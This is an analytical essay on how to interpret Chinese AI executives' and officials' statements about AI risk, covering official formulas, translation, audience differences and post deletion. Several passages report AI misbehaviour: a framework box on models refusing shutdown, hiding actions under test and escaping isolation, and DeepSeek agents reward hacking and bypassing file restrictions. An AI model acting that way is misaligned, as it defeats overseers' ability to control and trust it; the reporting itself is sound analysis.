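Colville is right that the pledge can't show that any signatory fears rogue AI, because a company could sign it with only political content in mind. But the standards don't show that the signatories did so. The word *anquan* alone doesn't identify the threat a speaker means, so an analyst has to look at the rest of the sentence. An executive who mentions *anquan* alongside hackers or harmful content is talking about something other than loss of control.

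The formula *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全), usually translated as "balancing development and security", is older than the current argument about AI. It was in the Five-Year Plan China adopted in 2021, where "security" included food and energy supplies. The formula also doesn't specify how to balance the two. Qiushi's website calls it a "bottom-line consensus" and asks for both room for industry to experiment and red lines that nobody may cross. Supporters of faster or slower AI development can both use the formula, so it reveals almost nothing about the speaker.

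"Human control" is also an official formula, though it seems more specific. China's national AI ethics code of September 2021 said that AI should always stay under human control, in a passage about people's right to switch a system off. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An executive who promises to keep AI controllable might therefore mean mainly that the company will buy Chinese chips.

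*Shikong* (失控), loss of control, is the term closest to what worries people at American labs. It entered official texts gradually, as one can reconstruct from AsiaOne's September 2026 report on how China is preparing for AI escaping human control, from Zhong Yan and from the DigiChina specialists:

| Date | Source | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework, under the internet regulator | Future AI might compete with humans for control |
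| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | A sudden "leap" in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| January 2026 | Xi, to a Politburo study session | Loss of control of future technologies in general |
| May 2026 | Regulators' joint guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control", listed beside data poisoning and software flaws |
| July 2026 | Xi, at the World AI Conference | His first known mention of loss of control specific to AI |
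| July 2026 | Zhong Yan's commentary on *Qiushi*'s website | More and more people see loss of control as a real risk |
| November 2026 | Essay in the printed *Qiushi* | AI might threaten human survival |

The May guidelines show that even *shikong* ("out of control") has a mild sense. The word can describe an agent that deletes the wrong files or one that copies itself to escape its owners, so an executive who uses it could mean either.

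### Expert readers disagree about the same words

Xi's July speech was public and there was little doubt about who was speaking, but specialists still interpreted it differently. Arcesati thought its explicit mention of loss of control was new and interesting, but found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether AI systems will pursue the goals their makers intend. She thought the best clue was the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. She also drew on an essay that the Party's top theory journal had published the day before. Taken at face value, the essay suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power in a world full of AI.

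Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group started from the same phrase but put more weight on its position in Xi's speech. She said leaders used to mention safety in a catch-all line near the end of a speech, but Xi had placed it prominently. Lu called this "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and linked it to Chinese models catching up with American ones. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Schaefer focused more on what the speech meant for companies, and expected more testing before release and tighter rules.

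These readings are partly compatible. Xi was giving AI risk more attention and regulation would probably follow, but the speech doesn't show what sort of accident he had in mind. Three professionals couldn't work that out from a prepared text by the most closely watched politician in China, so anyone is unlikely to work it out from an executive's two sentences at a trade fair.

The *Qiushi* essay produced a sharper dispute. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") appeared on 16 November 2026 under the byline of Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Party publications often use pen names, and this byline looks like one. Near the end of a long paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop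 goals that differ from human expectations, and risks that threaten human survival might even appear.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's view and not a change of policy. They can also disagree about Qing Yuan's term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). *Baofa* is an everyday word for an eruption or outbreak, so some Chinese readers hear a looser "intelligence burst". The usual translation of "intelligence explosion" is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸).

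Sheehan's point about authority is sound. AsiaOne reports that an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website had already described the 2025 framework as guarding against threats to human survival, but the idea later appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal. *Qiushi*'s editors evidently still stood by the passage, because their website, 求是网, reprinted it word for word on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

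The case for a change of policy is much weaker. The essay describes the danger in darker terms than anything Xi said in July, but its proposals include the same fifty characters about laws, monitoring and human control. Qing Yuan uses the danger to argue that no country can cope alone, then criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and working in exclusive clubs. The essay doesn't call for a slowdown. It also came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where Trump said they agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, so some of its urgency may have been meant for that meeting.

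The practical effect for executives is the same whoever is right. Since 16 November, anyone in China who wants to say that AI could threaten human survival has been able to cite *Qiushi*, so saying it takes less courage and reveals less about the speaker's private beliefs. Silence on the subject has also become slightly more informative, because executives have less reason to fear the censor, though they have as much commercial reason to be cautious as before.

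### Why the date changes the meaning

The essay illustrates a general rule that what people say before an official line exists reveals more than what they say afterward. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that experts in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway while top-level policy is unsettled, so what they choose to say then is some indication of what they think.

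An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that before officials endorsed the idea that AI could escape human control, 20 in 100 worried executives would have said it publicly, but only 2 in 100 unworried ones. A worried executive would have been ten times as likely as an unworried one to say it. Suppose that after the endorsement, those numbers rose to 90 and 75. A worried executive would then be only 1.2 times as likely to say it, so hearing it would barely help tell the two groups apart.

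The scientists made remarks in both periods. Huang Tiejun, of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines surpassing the human brain and admitted that nobody knew whether "angels or devils" would result. In 2023 he signed an American-organised open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By mid-2025 he was arguing that the answer to AI risk was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear, which fits the official preference for developing AI and adding safeguards. He may have believed all of it, but the signature is much better evidence of his views because nobody had given him a reason to sign. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said at a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control" even though machines were still rudimentary. He said this nearly two years before the regulator's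 first framework, but he was also chief scientist of a company selling AI security, which gave him a commercial reason to sound worried.

The executives have left less evidence. In May 2024, before the regulator had published anything on loss of control, Robin Li forecast that AGI was more than ten years away. Liang Wenfeng said "Our destination is AGI" the same year. Li's remark concerns timing and Liang's concerns ambition, so their early dates don't help show what either man believed about AI's dangers.

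The rule also works only if a speaker learns the official line when everyone else does. Staff at Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the 2025 framework, so executives at both companies could have known its wording months before its release. A remark from either company in the summer of 2025 that seems independent might have been drawn from the framework.

### Different words for the same idea

Marking official formulas helps analysts avoid mistaking shared wording for shared belief. Analysts can also miss a shared idea because the wording differs. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes this problem for recursive self-improvement, which American labs talk about constantly. Chinese researchers have a literal translation, *digui ziwo gaijin* (递归自我改进), but Qian found Chinese labs doing similar work without using the term.

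In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records directly into training. The system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环) and described it in terms of "agentic capability" and the government's targets for adopting AI. MiniMax announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code, and said only that it was approaching "infinite agent scaling". Qian doesn't think the labs were hiding anything. Automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI, and Chinese researchers have no incentive to describe it in Silicon Valley's terms.

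Several of the executives do talk about self-improvement, but they describe a process that involves robots. Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and using the results of its actions to retrain it. Wu argues that a model can't keep improving on a fixed stock of human writing and needs feedback from the physical world, which will then let AI improve beyond what people taught it. Qian stresses that this loop would be far slower than one made only of software.

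The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who concluded that China's AI community pays less attention to recursive self-improvement, may partly have been listening for the wrong words. But translating every "closed loop" as "recursive self-improvement" is also a mistake, because an executive could mean years of robots learning in factories, which gives less reason to fear a sudden loss of control. The terms also change quickly. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Chinese lab leaders were discussing recursive self-improvement openly. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea".

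The term for AGI has a similar history. In 2017, readers could safely take *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) to mean "general-purpose AI". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses it for something separate from general-purpose models, which Qian takes as a sign that officials now mean AGI. The correct translation of the term in an executive's quotation therefore depends on the year of the quotation.

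### Eric Xu, 17 September 2026

Xu spoke to reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, five days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. By then, two Chinese officials had made related statements. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, and called for AI development that was open, inclusive and "for good and for all". According to Global Times, Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, though newspapers treated his answer as Beijing rejecting the slowdown. Global Times's own long attack on the slowdown as a bid for market dominance is dated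 18 September, after Xu spoke.

A reporter asked what Huawei made of the American calls. The key part of the answer exists in several versions:

| Version | What Xu said about speeding up |
|---|---|
| Reuters | Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they reach a point where they too could feel the risks |
| New York Post, as The Next Web paraphrased it | Chinese researchers must speed up so that they can also see the dangers |
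| ITHome, in Chinese | Chinese developers need to speed up to the level where they can feel the risks; then they may feel as the Americans do |
| A Chinese summary of the round table | China still has to quicken its pace for now; once it can really feel such risks, it may feel as the Americans do |

The American tabloid's version, from Stan's (2026) article *‘Speed up their pace’* for The Next Web, changes a tentative "may need to" to "must" and makes seeing the danger the purpose of going faster, which sounds reckless. In the Chinese summary, Mu's (母, 2026) *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, feeling the risk comes later, and the reason for speeding up is simply that China is behind.

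None of these is a verbatim record, so an analyst shouldn't draw conclusions from the purpose clause. The English that Reuters quotes reads like a live interpreter's, ITHome's Chinese reads like a translation back from English, and the summary is an edited text that appeared nearly three weeks later, so someone could have polished the wording.

The summary can be read line by line. Xu began by saying that Chinese models are mostly open source, so their progress is visible. This follows the official line, since Xi had renewed China's commitment to open source in July, and it implicitly criticizes the closed American labs. Xu then said that the leading American companies have more computing power and that perhaps only they know how far they have got. This remark repeats no official formula and concedes that the Americans are ahead, which is unflattering for a Chinese company to say, but Huawei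 sells computing equipment and benefits when people think China needs more of it.

Xu then made the remark that gave Reuters its headline. In the Chinese summary, he says that the risks the Americans feel "may not be felt strongly" in China, which leaves room for mild concern. The Reuters version removes that room by having him say that people in China "cannot" perceive them. He went on to call for speeding up, but official policy and Huawei's interest in winning orders would have led him to do so whatever he believed.

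Xu finished by saying he had always believed that AI must develop while its risks are kept under control, and that it should turn "toward good" and not "toward evil". Nearly all of this is official formula. The first half paraphrases "balancing development and security", and "toward good" (*xiangshan*, 向善) appears in Xi's speech. Yet this is the only sentence in the answer that Xu introduced as his own long-held belief, so phrases like "I have always believed" don't help identify sincere remarks.

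The claim left after these deletions is that American developers may be perceiving a real danger and that Chinese developers might one day feel the same. Xu didn't accuse the Americans of scaremongering, as Guo had, or of protecting their market, as the *Global Times* was about to. That is modest evidence that he doesn't regard the fear as pure pretence, though it could also be good manners in front of foreign reporters. Someone can hold his premise sincerely. Zilan Qian, who works in Oxford and has no Chinese employer to please, told the Wall Street Journal that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because they are closer to the frontier. Xu's answer doesn't indicate how likely he thinks loss of control is.

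### Chen Deli at Wuzhen, November 2025

DeepSeek sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher, to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in Liang's place. Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* quotes him as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within the next decade and said technology companies would need to act as a "defender".

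Gizmodo's writer thought Chen's remarks about unemployment sounded like "the literal party line". The evidence was circumstantial. The government organised the conference, and about a week earlier Xi had called for a global body to govern AI and make it a "public good for the international community". But Xi was talking about international institutions, not unemployment. To show that an executive is repeating an official formula, an analyst needs matching words or at least a matching claim, not just a shared subject or tone of concern.

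Chen's enthusiasm for the technology matches official enthusiasm, so it can be discounted as evidence of his own views. The "defender" remark should probably be discounted too, because it resembles the official expectation that companies take responsibility for what they build, although the English word could stand for either a stock Chinese term or an unusual one. But Chen said more than he had to when he gave a negative verdict on the social effects. Official texts pair AI's risks with its opportunities and favor development, and they don't conclude that the effect on society will be bad.

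Chen's pessimism about jobs did not take much courage to express, because Chinese censors tolerate complaints about AI and jobs when speakers frame them as a matter of responsible governance, as he did. DeepSeek had also been almost silent in public since Liang met Xi in February 2025, so the company probably discussed Chen's remarks before he broke that nine-month silence at a government conference. The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek considered pessimism about jobs acceptable and that Chen was probably sincere about it. His remarks also bear on timelines, since he implied that AI will be able to replace a great many workers within ten years. He didn't mention loss of control, so his remarks don't show that DeepSeek fears catastrophe.

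### How readers go wrong

The most common error is to treat an official formula as evidence of what an executive believes. Readers make this error when they quote Xu's closing sentence as proof that Huawei takes AI risk seriously, or count the signatures on the *anquan* pledge as six worried executives. If an executive who didn't believe a sentence would have said it anyway, the sentence should not change the analyst's estimate.

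An official phrase should leave a reader's estimate of the speaker's concern about AI risk unchanged, but experienced China-watchers are more prone to lower it because they take the phrase as a sign of insincerity. People can believe what they are also expected to say. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate. This resembles the official formula "balancing development and security". But his laboratory supports one of the largest and best clusters of AI safety research in China, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. A reader who assumed there was nothing behind the slogan would have been wrong about him, and only the laboratory's work could have shown that.

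Translation introduces errors that a careful reading of the English can't fix. Arcesati and Lu both singled out a phrase in Xi's speech that appears as "inherent and secondary risks" in DigiChina's English and "intrinsic and derivative risks" in AsiaOne's, so a reader comparing the two could mistake one formula for two separate ideas. A translator who chooses "safety" for *anquan*, which can also mean "security", has already decided what the speaker was worried about. Without a reliable Chinese text, an analyst can use only what independent translations agree on. For Xu, that means the American lead, the advice to speed up and the possibility of sharing the Americans' fears later, but not the claim that China should hurry in order to find out how dangerous AI is.

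## Comparing remarks to domestic and foreign audiences

Besides marking official formulas to set aside, an analyst can make a matched comparison. The analyst finds two remarks by the same executive, on the same subject and close together in time, one made to Chinese listeners and one to foreigners, and asks why they differ. The foreign remark is often not the honest one, though people who use this method casually tend to assume it is because the speaker was further from the censor.

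### What has to match

The two remarks must answer the same question, and neither the official line nor the technology should have moved much between them. Other features can also produce a difference that has nothing to do with the listeners' nationality:

- **Language.** Two translations of the same Chinese word can create a contrast the speaker never made.
- **Venue.** Executives give sales pitches at their own product launches and behave deferentially at government conferences.
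- **Interviewer.** If only the American reporter asks about extinction, the Chinese interview will contain no answer about it.
- **Format.** A keynote is a prepared text, while a live answer may be clumsy or unguarded.
- **Vetting.** A press office may have edited one text and never seen the other.

Comparing even a perfectly matched pair of remarks measures the difference in pressure at home and abroad, not what the executive privately believes. Let B be how worried an executive privately is, H the amount by which pressure at home shifts what they say, and F the amount by which pressure abroad shifts it. The home remark is then B + H and the foreign remark is B + F. Subtracting the home remark from the foreign one cancels B and leaves F − H.

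Suppose analysts could score worry about AI risk from 0 to 10, and an executive sounds like a 3 at home and a 6 abroad. The executive's private worry could be a 6, with three points hidden at home. It could also be a 3, with three points added abroad to seem responsible, or an 8, with five points held back at home and two abroad. Treating the foreign remark as sincere means assuming that the executive neither exaggerates nor hides worry abroad.

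An analyst can narrow the range of an executive's possible beliefs by knowing whether each audience leads him to overstate or understate his worry about AI. If his remarks score 3 for worry at home and 6 abroad, and he understates his worry at home and overstates it abroad, his actual worry lies between 3 and 6. If he understates it to both audiences, it is at least 6. The direction of the pressure at home depends on the question. Abroad it depends on the listener, since executives benefit from expressing worry at a safety conference but not to a customer. Identical remarks to both audiences don't prove sincerity, because the executive could be following a company script.

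The audiences also overlap. Chinese outlets translate what executives tell foreign reporters, as ITHome did with Eric Xu's answer in September 2026, so an executive speaking to foreigners has to satisfy Beijing too. Remarks to foreigners are more constrained in that respect, because much of what executives say in Chinese never reaches English readers.

### Telling foreigners what they want to hear

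The Chinese state has worked for decades to address foreign audiences separately. According to the China Media Project's *The CMP Dictionary*, it launched the English-language newspaper China Daily in June 1981 to communicate official views abroad. Anne-Marie Brady's *Authoritarianism Goes Global (II): China's Foreign Propaganda Machine* (2015) describes heavy investment in raising the country's approval ratings overseas, with only partial success. The American research organisation CNA found that Chinese state media were tailoring their reporting to specific audiences and adding languages beyond Chinese and English. This is a reason not to assume that remarks in English are more candid, although none of it shows how private companies behave.

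According to CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter assembled about 8 million articles from 80 newspapers in 70 countries and measured in several ways how far the coverage favoured each regime. They also ran a list experiment in China. They found no evidence that propaganda changed citizens' beliefs, although exposure to it could make people less likely to protest by reminding them to be afraid.

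The headline comparison is between countries, so it doesn't measure how much a Chinese outlet changes its message in English. The Chinese result still suggests why the Chinese and English versions might differ. If domestic propaganda works through fear, it doesn't have to convince people. Foreigners don't have that fear, so a message to them has to be persuasive. The English version could therefore sound more measured and plausible without being more sincere.

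In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jordan Schneider thought Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai might be a "barbarian handling exercise" like his 2017 speech at the World Economic Forum, where Xi presented China as a counterweight to American tariffs and later used economic coercion against its neighbours. Schneider mainly doubted what Xi said about openness, because he didn't expect Xi to let a Chinese lab give away a model with powerful hacking abilities. His suspicion fits the passage on AI safety less well, because officials have since repeated that passage almost word for word in documents for Chinese readers.

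Chen Deli of DeepSeek, also known as Victor Chen, gave his warnings at the Wuzhen conference in November 2025, on a panel of Chinese founders with a Chinese moderator, so foreigners are not the only ones who hear such warnings. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* is considerably darker than the short quotations that circulated in English. Chen said technology companies should act as "evangelists" for the next three to five years, then as "whistleblowers" about which jobs will disappear, and in ten to twenty years as "guardians of humanity" who at a minimum protect human safety. He told the audience that AI could become smarter than humans and "a subject in society", and that nobody could really slow it down because some company would always push ahead.

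Unemployment and the collapse of the social order are still the only dangers Chen spelled out. But "protect human safety" goes further than a warning about jobs, and an analyst who had only the English press quotations would have missed it. Foreign reporters covered the event too, so it wasn't a purely domestic audience. (The transcript needs care as well. Under Chen's name it prints a passage about public panic that is plainly the second half of another panellist's answer.)

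### The same framework in Chinese and English

On 14 September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, released a third version of the country's AI safety framework. Thorbecke (2026), in the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, highlighted the framework's warning of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. She noted that the document was also published in English, "clearly aimed for Western audiences".

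The English edition of the 2026 text does address foreigners, but it can't explain why that text is more alarming than its predecessors, which were also available in English. TC260 supplied its own English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), and *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European standards office in China, links to a bilingual edition of the second version.

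The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the same warning. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, with models learning, optimising and recursively improving themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. A box in the Chinese half describes industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid what they had done when they detected a test, or escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework also mentions risks to human survival and proposes studying shared rules for catastrophic risks, while calling AI innovation and development the first priority.

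The English edition does not look like a carefully crafted message either. Its table of contents follows the Chinese one section by section, translates *yansheng* (衍生) as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, and misspells "management".

The warning does disappear from some accounts of the framework, all of them in Chinese:

| Text | Main readers | Warning about self-acceleration |
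|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0, Chinese half | Chinese officials, companies and specialists | Yes |
| Framework 3.0, English half, as Thorbecke quotes it | Foreign officials and specialists | Yes |
| Announcement on 14 September | Chinese news readers | No |
| State broadcaster's report on 17 September | Chinese news readers | No |

The announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), appeared on the Xinhua news agency's website, which took it from the internet regulator's WeChat account. The announcement repeats the preface's next sentence, about responding to new trends and challenges, nearly word for word but omits the warning just before it. The broadcaster's report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), quotes experts on contaminated training data, back doors in open-source software and the division of duties between government and companies.

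Both items are short, and any summary leaves things out. The regulator also posted the full document on its website, where anyone in China could read the warning. But officials evidently didn't choose to put it in front of ordinary news readers. The difference in this case is between material for specialists and material for the general public, and foreigners happened to get the specialist material. An analyst who compared the English framework with the Chinese announcement would have wrongly concluded that Beijing warns foreigners about runaway AI and keeps quiet about it at home.

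State media presented the framework as a sign of China's goodwill to both foreign and Chinese readers. An expert told China Daily that the 2025 version demonstrated openness and a willingness to cooperate, and experts quoted by 央广网 a year later told Chinese readers much the same thing.

The framework's date matters more for executives than its language, because it gave them official cover to voice concern about self-improving AI two months before the *Qiushi* essay. This may partly explain why Chinese lab heads were discussing the subject so freely by November.

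### Wu Yongming on superintelligence

Wu's keynote at Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025 is a good domestic speech to compare with remarks to foreign audiences, because Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* provides a full English transcript. Wu called AGI inevitable and said AI would advance to superintelligence in three stages: learning from people, assisting them and surpassing them. In the last stage, AI would build its own training infrastructure and upgrade its own design. American researchers who fear losing control of AI describe nearly the same process.

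Near the end of the speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future," and then described programmers who give an instruction at night and find a finished system in the morning. He never mentioned any danger, and because a full transcript is available, there is no doubt that the omission was his own.

Afra Wang's *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) includes a shorter English version of the same speech. That version leaves out the two sentences that matter most here, the question about coexistence and Wu's answer, so someone who read only that text would think Wu had never raised the issue.

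Six weeks later, on 7 November, Wu spoke at the government's internet conference in Wuzhen, in front of more officials and foreign guests. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, reports that he again described three stages leading to superintelligence and argued that they would require a "super AI cloud". In the terms used above, F − H is about zero, which would be expected both if Wu were sincere and if he were following a company script. Alibaba had a commercial interest in the message. In Hangzhou, Wu had predicted that only five or six such clouds would survive worldwide and promised 380 billion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure over three years.

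Specialists disagree about how much of the vision was Wu's own. Afra Wang saw the speech as a break from the caution of Chinese technology companies after the authorities punished Jack Ma in 2020, and described Wu as unusually reserved and someone who rarely speaks in public. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, cites Wu's words as a sign that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable. If, as Johnson suggests, firms are aligning themselves with national directives, the speech would be poor evidence of Wu's personal views.

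Johnson shows that AGI had entered official plans by 2025. But none of the policy passages he quotes mentions superintelligence, so Wu went further than the official line required. Wu's claim was an ambitious one tied to a product, however, so it gives little evidence of whether he sees a danger.

Alibaba's earnings calls would be a better second source for this comparison than Wuzhen. Analysts ask live questions on these calls, and a company that misleads them can face legal trouble. A remark about uncontrollable AI would stand out there. Silence would mean very little, because analysts ask about capital spending and profit margins, and few will ask the head of a cloud business about existential risk from AI.

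### Tang Jie on X

According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told Elon Musk on X in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. China blocks X, so Tang was addressing foreigners, in a short public exchange with a rival, and those conditions favour boasting.

The post is evidence of Tang's timelines, or of the timelines he wanted Musk to believe. Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed the White House enough that it set up what ChinaTalk calls a de facto licensing regime for the most advanced models. Tang presented matching Mythos as an achievement. He may see little danger in such a model, or he may think China needs one despite the danger.

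Tang's written case for open models isn't a proper comparison for the post, because it is about whether openness makes AI more secure, while the post is about when China will catch up. Any difference between them might come from the subject rather than the audience. A proper comparison would be a forecast in Chinese, from about the same month, of when a Chinese lab would reach Mythos's level. If Tang were more cautious at home, Tang would most likely be trying to avoid attention from regulators, who were already considering limits on foreign access to China's best models.

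Executives who address foreign audiences also face very different pressures from one another. Tang told Musk that China was about to catch up. Three months later Eric Xu, who was selling computing equipment rather than models, told reporters that China was still behind.

In an invented scenario about a future Zhipu model, ChinaTalk also writes that Tang and his team had "deeply internalized the risks" of misuse. A search for Tang's views on AI risk could easily turn up that sentence without the context, and a reader could mistake it for reporting.

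### Investors

Investors can punish a company for leaving things out, so a company might describe dangers in a prospectus that its executives would never mention on stage. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic, for example, flagged concerns about "existential" dangers to investors in the prospectus for its 2026 share offering. Dario Amodei had been saying such things in public for years, so the passage reveals little new about his beliefs, but it does show that a company can warn of catastrophe in writing while trying to sell shares.

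Zhipu and MiniMax, both listed in Hong Kong, also had to describe material risks to investors in their listing documents. Any company in this business has to worry about illegal content, new regulations and customers who misuse its models, so mentioning those risks is weak evidence of what its founders think about superintelligence. A warning that the company's own models might act outside human direction would be more informative, particularly if it went beyond standard legal wording.

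Even that sentence would be only modest evidence of what a founder believes. Lawyers draft the risk section, and they have good reason to include too much, because an omission may lead to a lawsuit and an extra warning does no harm. The sentence's absence would be even weaker evidence, since lawyers focus on events that would lower the share price and lead shareholders to sue, which gives them little reason to mention human extinction. These documents are also subject to official influence, because mainland companies listing in Hong Kong have to file with the securities regulator in Beijing.

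### Engineers

Technical readers want to know what broke and how the authors fixed it, not reassuring generalities. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests its AI agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and one unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. Liang Wenfeng is among the authors.

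Under the design requirement "Agent execution is untrustworthy", Huang and colleagues explain in their paper that agents may corrupt files, exhaust resources or interfere with the system around them. Some agents cheated on their training tasks by looking for leftover answers in the platform's own files, a form of reward hacking. *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题* (刘, 2026) reports that after the engineers restricted access, agents tried to reach protected files by another route. Huang and colleagues concede that no single mechanism can prevent all such misbehaviour, and that their access controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour.

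DeepSeek's engineers treat this as a growing problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model released the same month, lists containing misbehaviour by "increasingly capable agents" among the main bottlenecks in training. Other Chinese developers have seen similar misbehaviour. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) cites research documents and experts on Chinese-powered agents that deceived people, got around restrictions and concealed failures. Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers may not yet feel the risks therefore needs qualifying, because some of them were documenting early signs of those risks by September 2026.

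The word "untrustworthy" sounds more ominous in a newspaper than in Huang and colleagues' research paper. When they refer to "untrusted model-generated code", they mean "untrusted" as security engineers do, for code they can't vouch for. Engineers design systems on the assumption that such code might do anything. The harms the paper describes are spoiled training runs and damaged infrastructure.

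Press reports also exaggerated Liang's part. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) attributed the findings to his "latest paper". 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek最新智能体论文*, counted more than 130 authors, with Liang listed last. In many scientific fields the last author is the senior figure who oversees the work, and the head of a company may be listed there even if he wrote none of the paper.

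Liang's name on the paper shows that he was willing to be publicly associated with an account of his own company's agents cheating. He very likely knows about the problem, given how much of DeepSeek's training depends on solving it. So the paper counts against the idea that he is calm because his models are too weak to misbehave. But it is weak evidence of whether he fears a catastrophe, because a founder would sign it whether they saw the cheating as an early sign of losing control or as an expensive bug.

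Engineers may not have been the only intended readers. 刘 notes that DeepSeek was preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market when the paper appeared. A detailed account of agents misbehaving and the measures to restrain them could reassure investors that the company runs its systems competently.

According to 范, DeepSeek is also setting up a process in which agents build training environments, new agents train in them, and the stronger agents that result build more. The paper was submitted on 19 September, five days after Framework 3.0 warned about AI that recursively improves itself. It presents the process as a way to get more training environments than people could build by hand. Engineers normally write this way, and the description doesn't reveal whether Liang thinks the regulators' warning applies to his company.

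## Tracking deleted and altered posts

Some of what executives publish is later deleted. A deleted remark can be more informative than one that stays up, because it may have been published before anyone vetted it. To use it, an analyst needs a copy made before the deletion and a good idea of who removed the original. Making the copy is mostly an engineering problem, but analysts often can't be sure who removed the post.

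### How often a tracker has to look

Most trackers use a program that repeatedly visits a fixed list of accounts, saves each new post and checks which saved posts have disappeared. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, did this on Weibo in unusually fine detail. They started with 25 users who posted about sensitive subjects, then added people whom those users often reposted and who had lost more than five posts. The list reached 3,567 accounts in 15 days. From 20 July to 8 September 2012 their program requested each account's 50 latest posts once a minute. It collected 2.38 million posts, of which 12.8 percent disappeared.

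Among the posts that Weibo itself removed, the most common lifetime was five to ten minutes. Almost 30 percent were gone within half an hour, about 40 percent within an hour and 90 percent within a day. A few lasted more than a month.

If a tracker visits every T minutes, its chance of catching a post that stays online for L minutes is L/T, when L is less than T. An hourly tracker therefore has a 17 percent chance of catching a post that lasts ten minutes, and a daily tracker less than 1 percent. At the deletion speeds Zhu and colleagues measured, hourly visits would miss at least 15 percent of removed posts, and daily visits would miss at least 38 percent, probably many more.

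The tracker also has to keep checking old posts. Within a few minutes on 22 August 2012, Weibo removed 14 posts that contained a mocking spelling of "Celestial Empire". Some of the posts were weeks old. Zhu and colleagues could miss such late removals because their program checked only each user's latest 50 posts.

Checking the accounts of eight executives once a minute would take 11,520 requests a day, far fewer than the roughly 5 million Zhu and colleagues made. The deletion speeds they measured are a rough guide at best, because they date from 2012 and come from users the censors had already noticed. Users who lost the most posts also tended to lose them fastest, so posts by an executive with no past deletions might stay up longer. Fame alone may not matter much, since neither follower numbers nor verified status significantly affected how long an original post lasted.

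A tracker can't find posts that Weibo shows only to the people who wrote them, however often it checks. The researchers discovered this practice by posting a sensitive abbreviation from one account and looking for it from another.

### Edited texts

Unlike a deletion, which leaves a dead link, an edit may leave no trace. To detect one, an analyst has to find two versions and compare them line by line. For a speech, that means comparing a recording or livestream with the text the company published.

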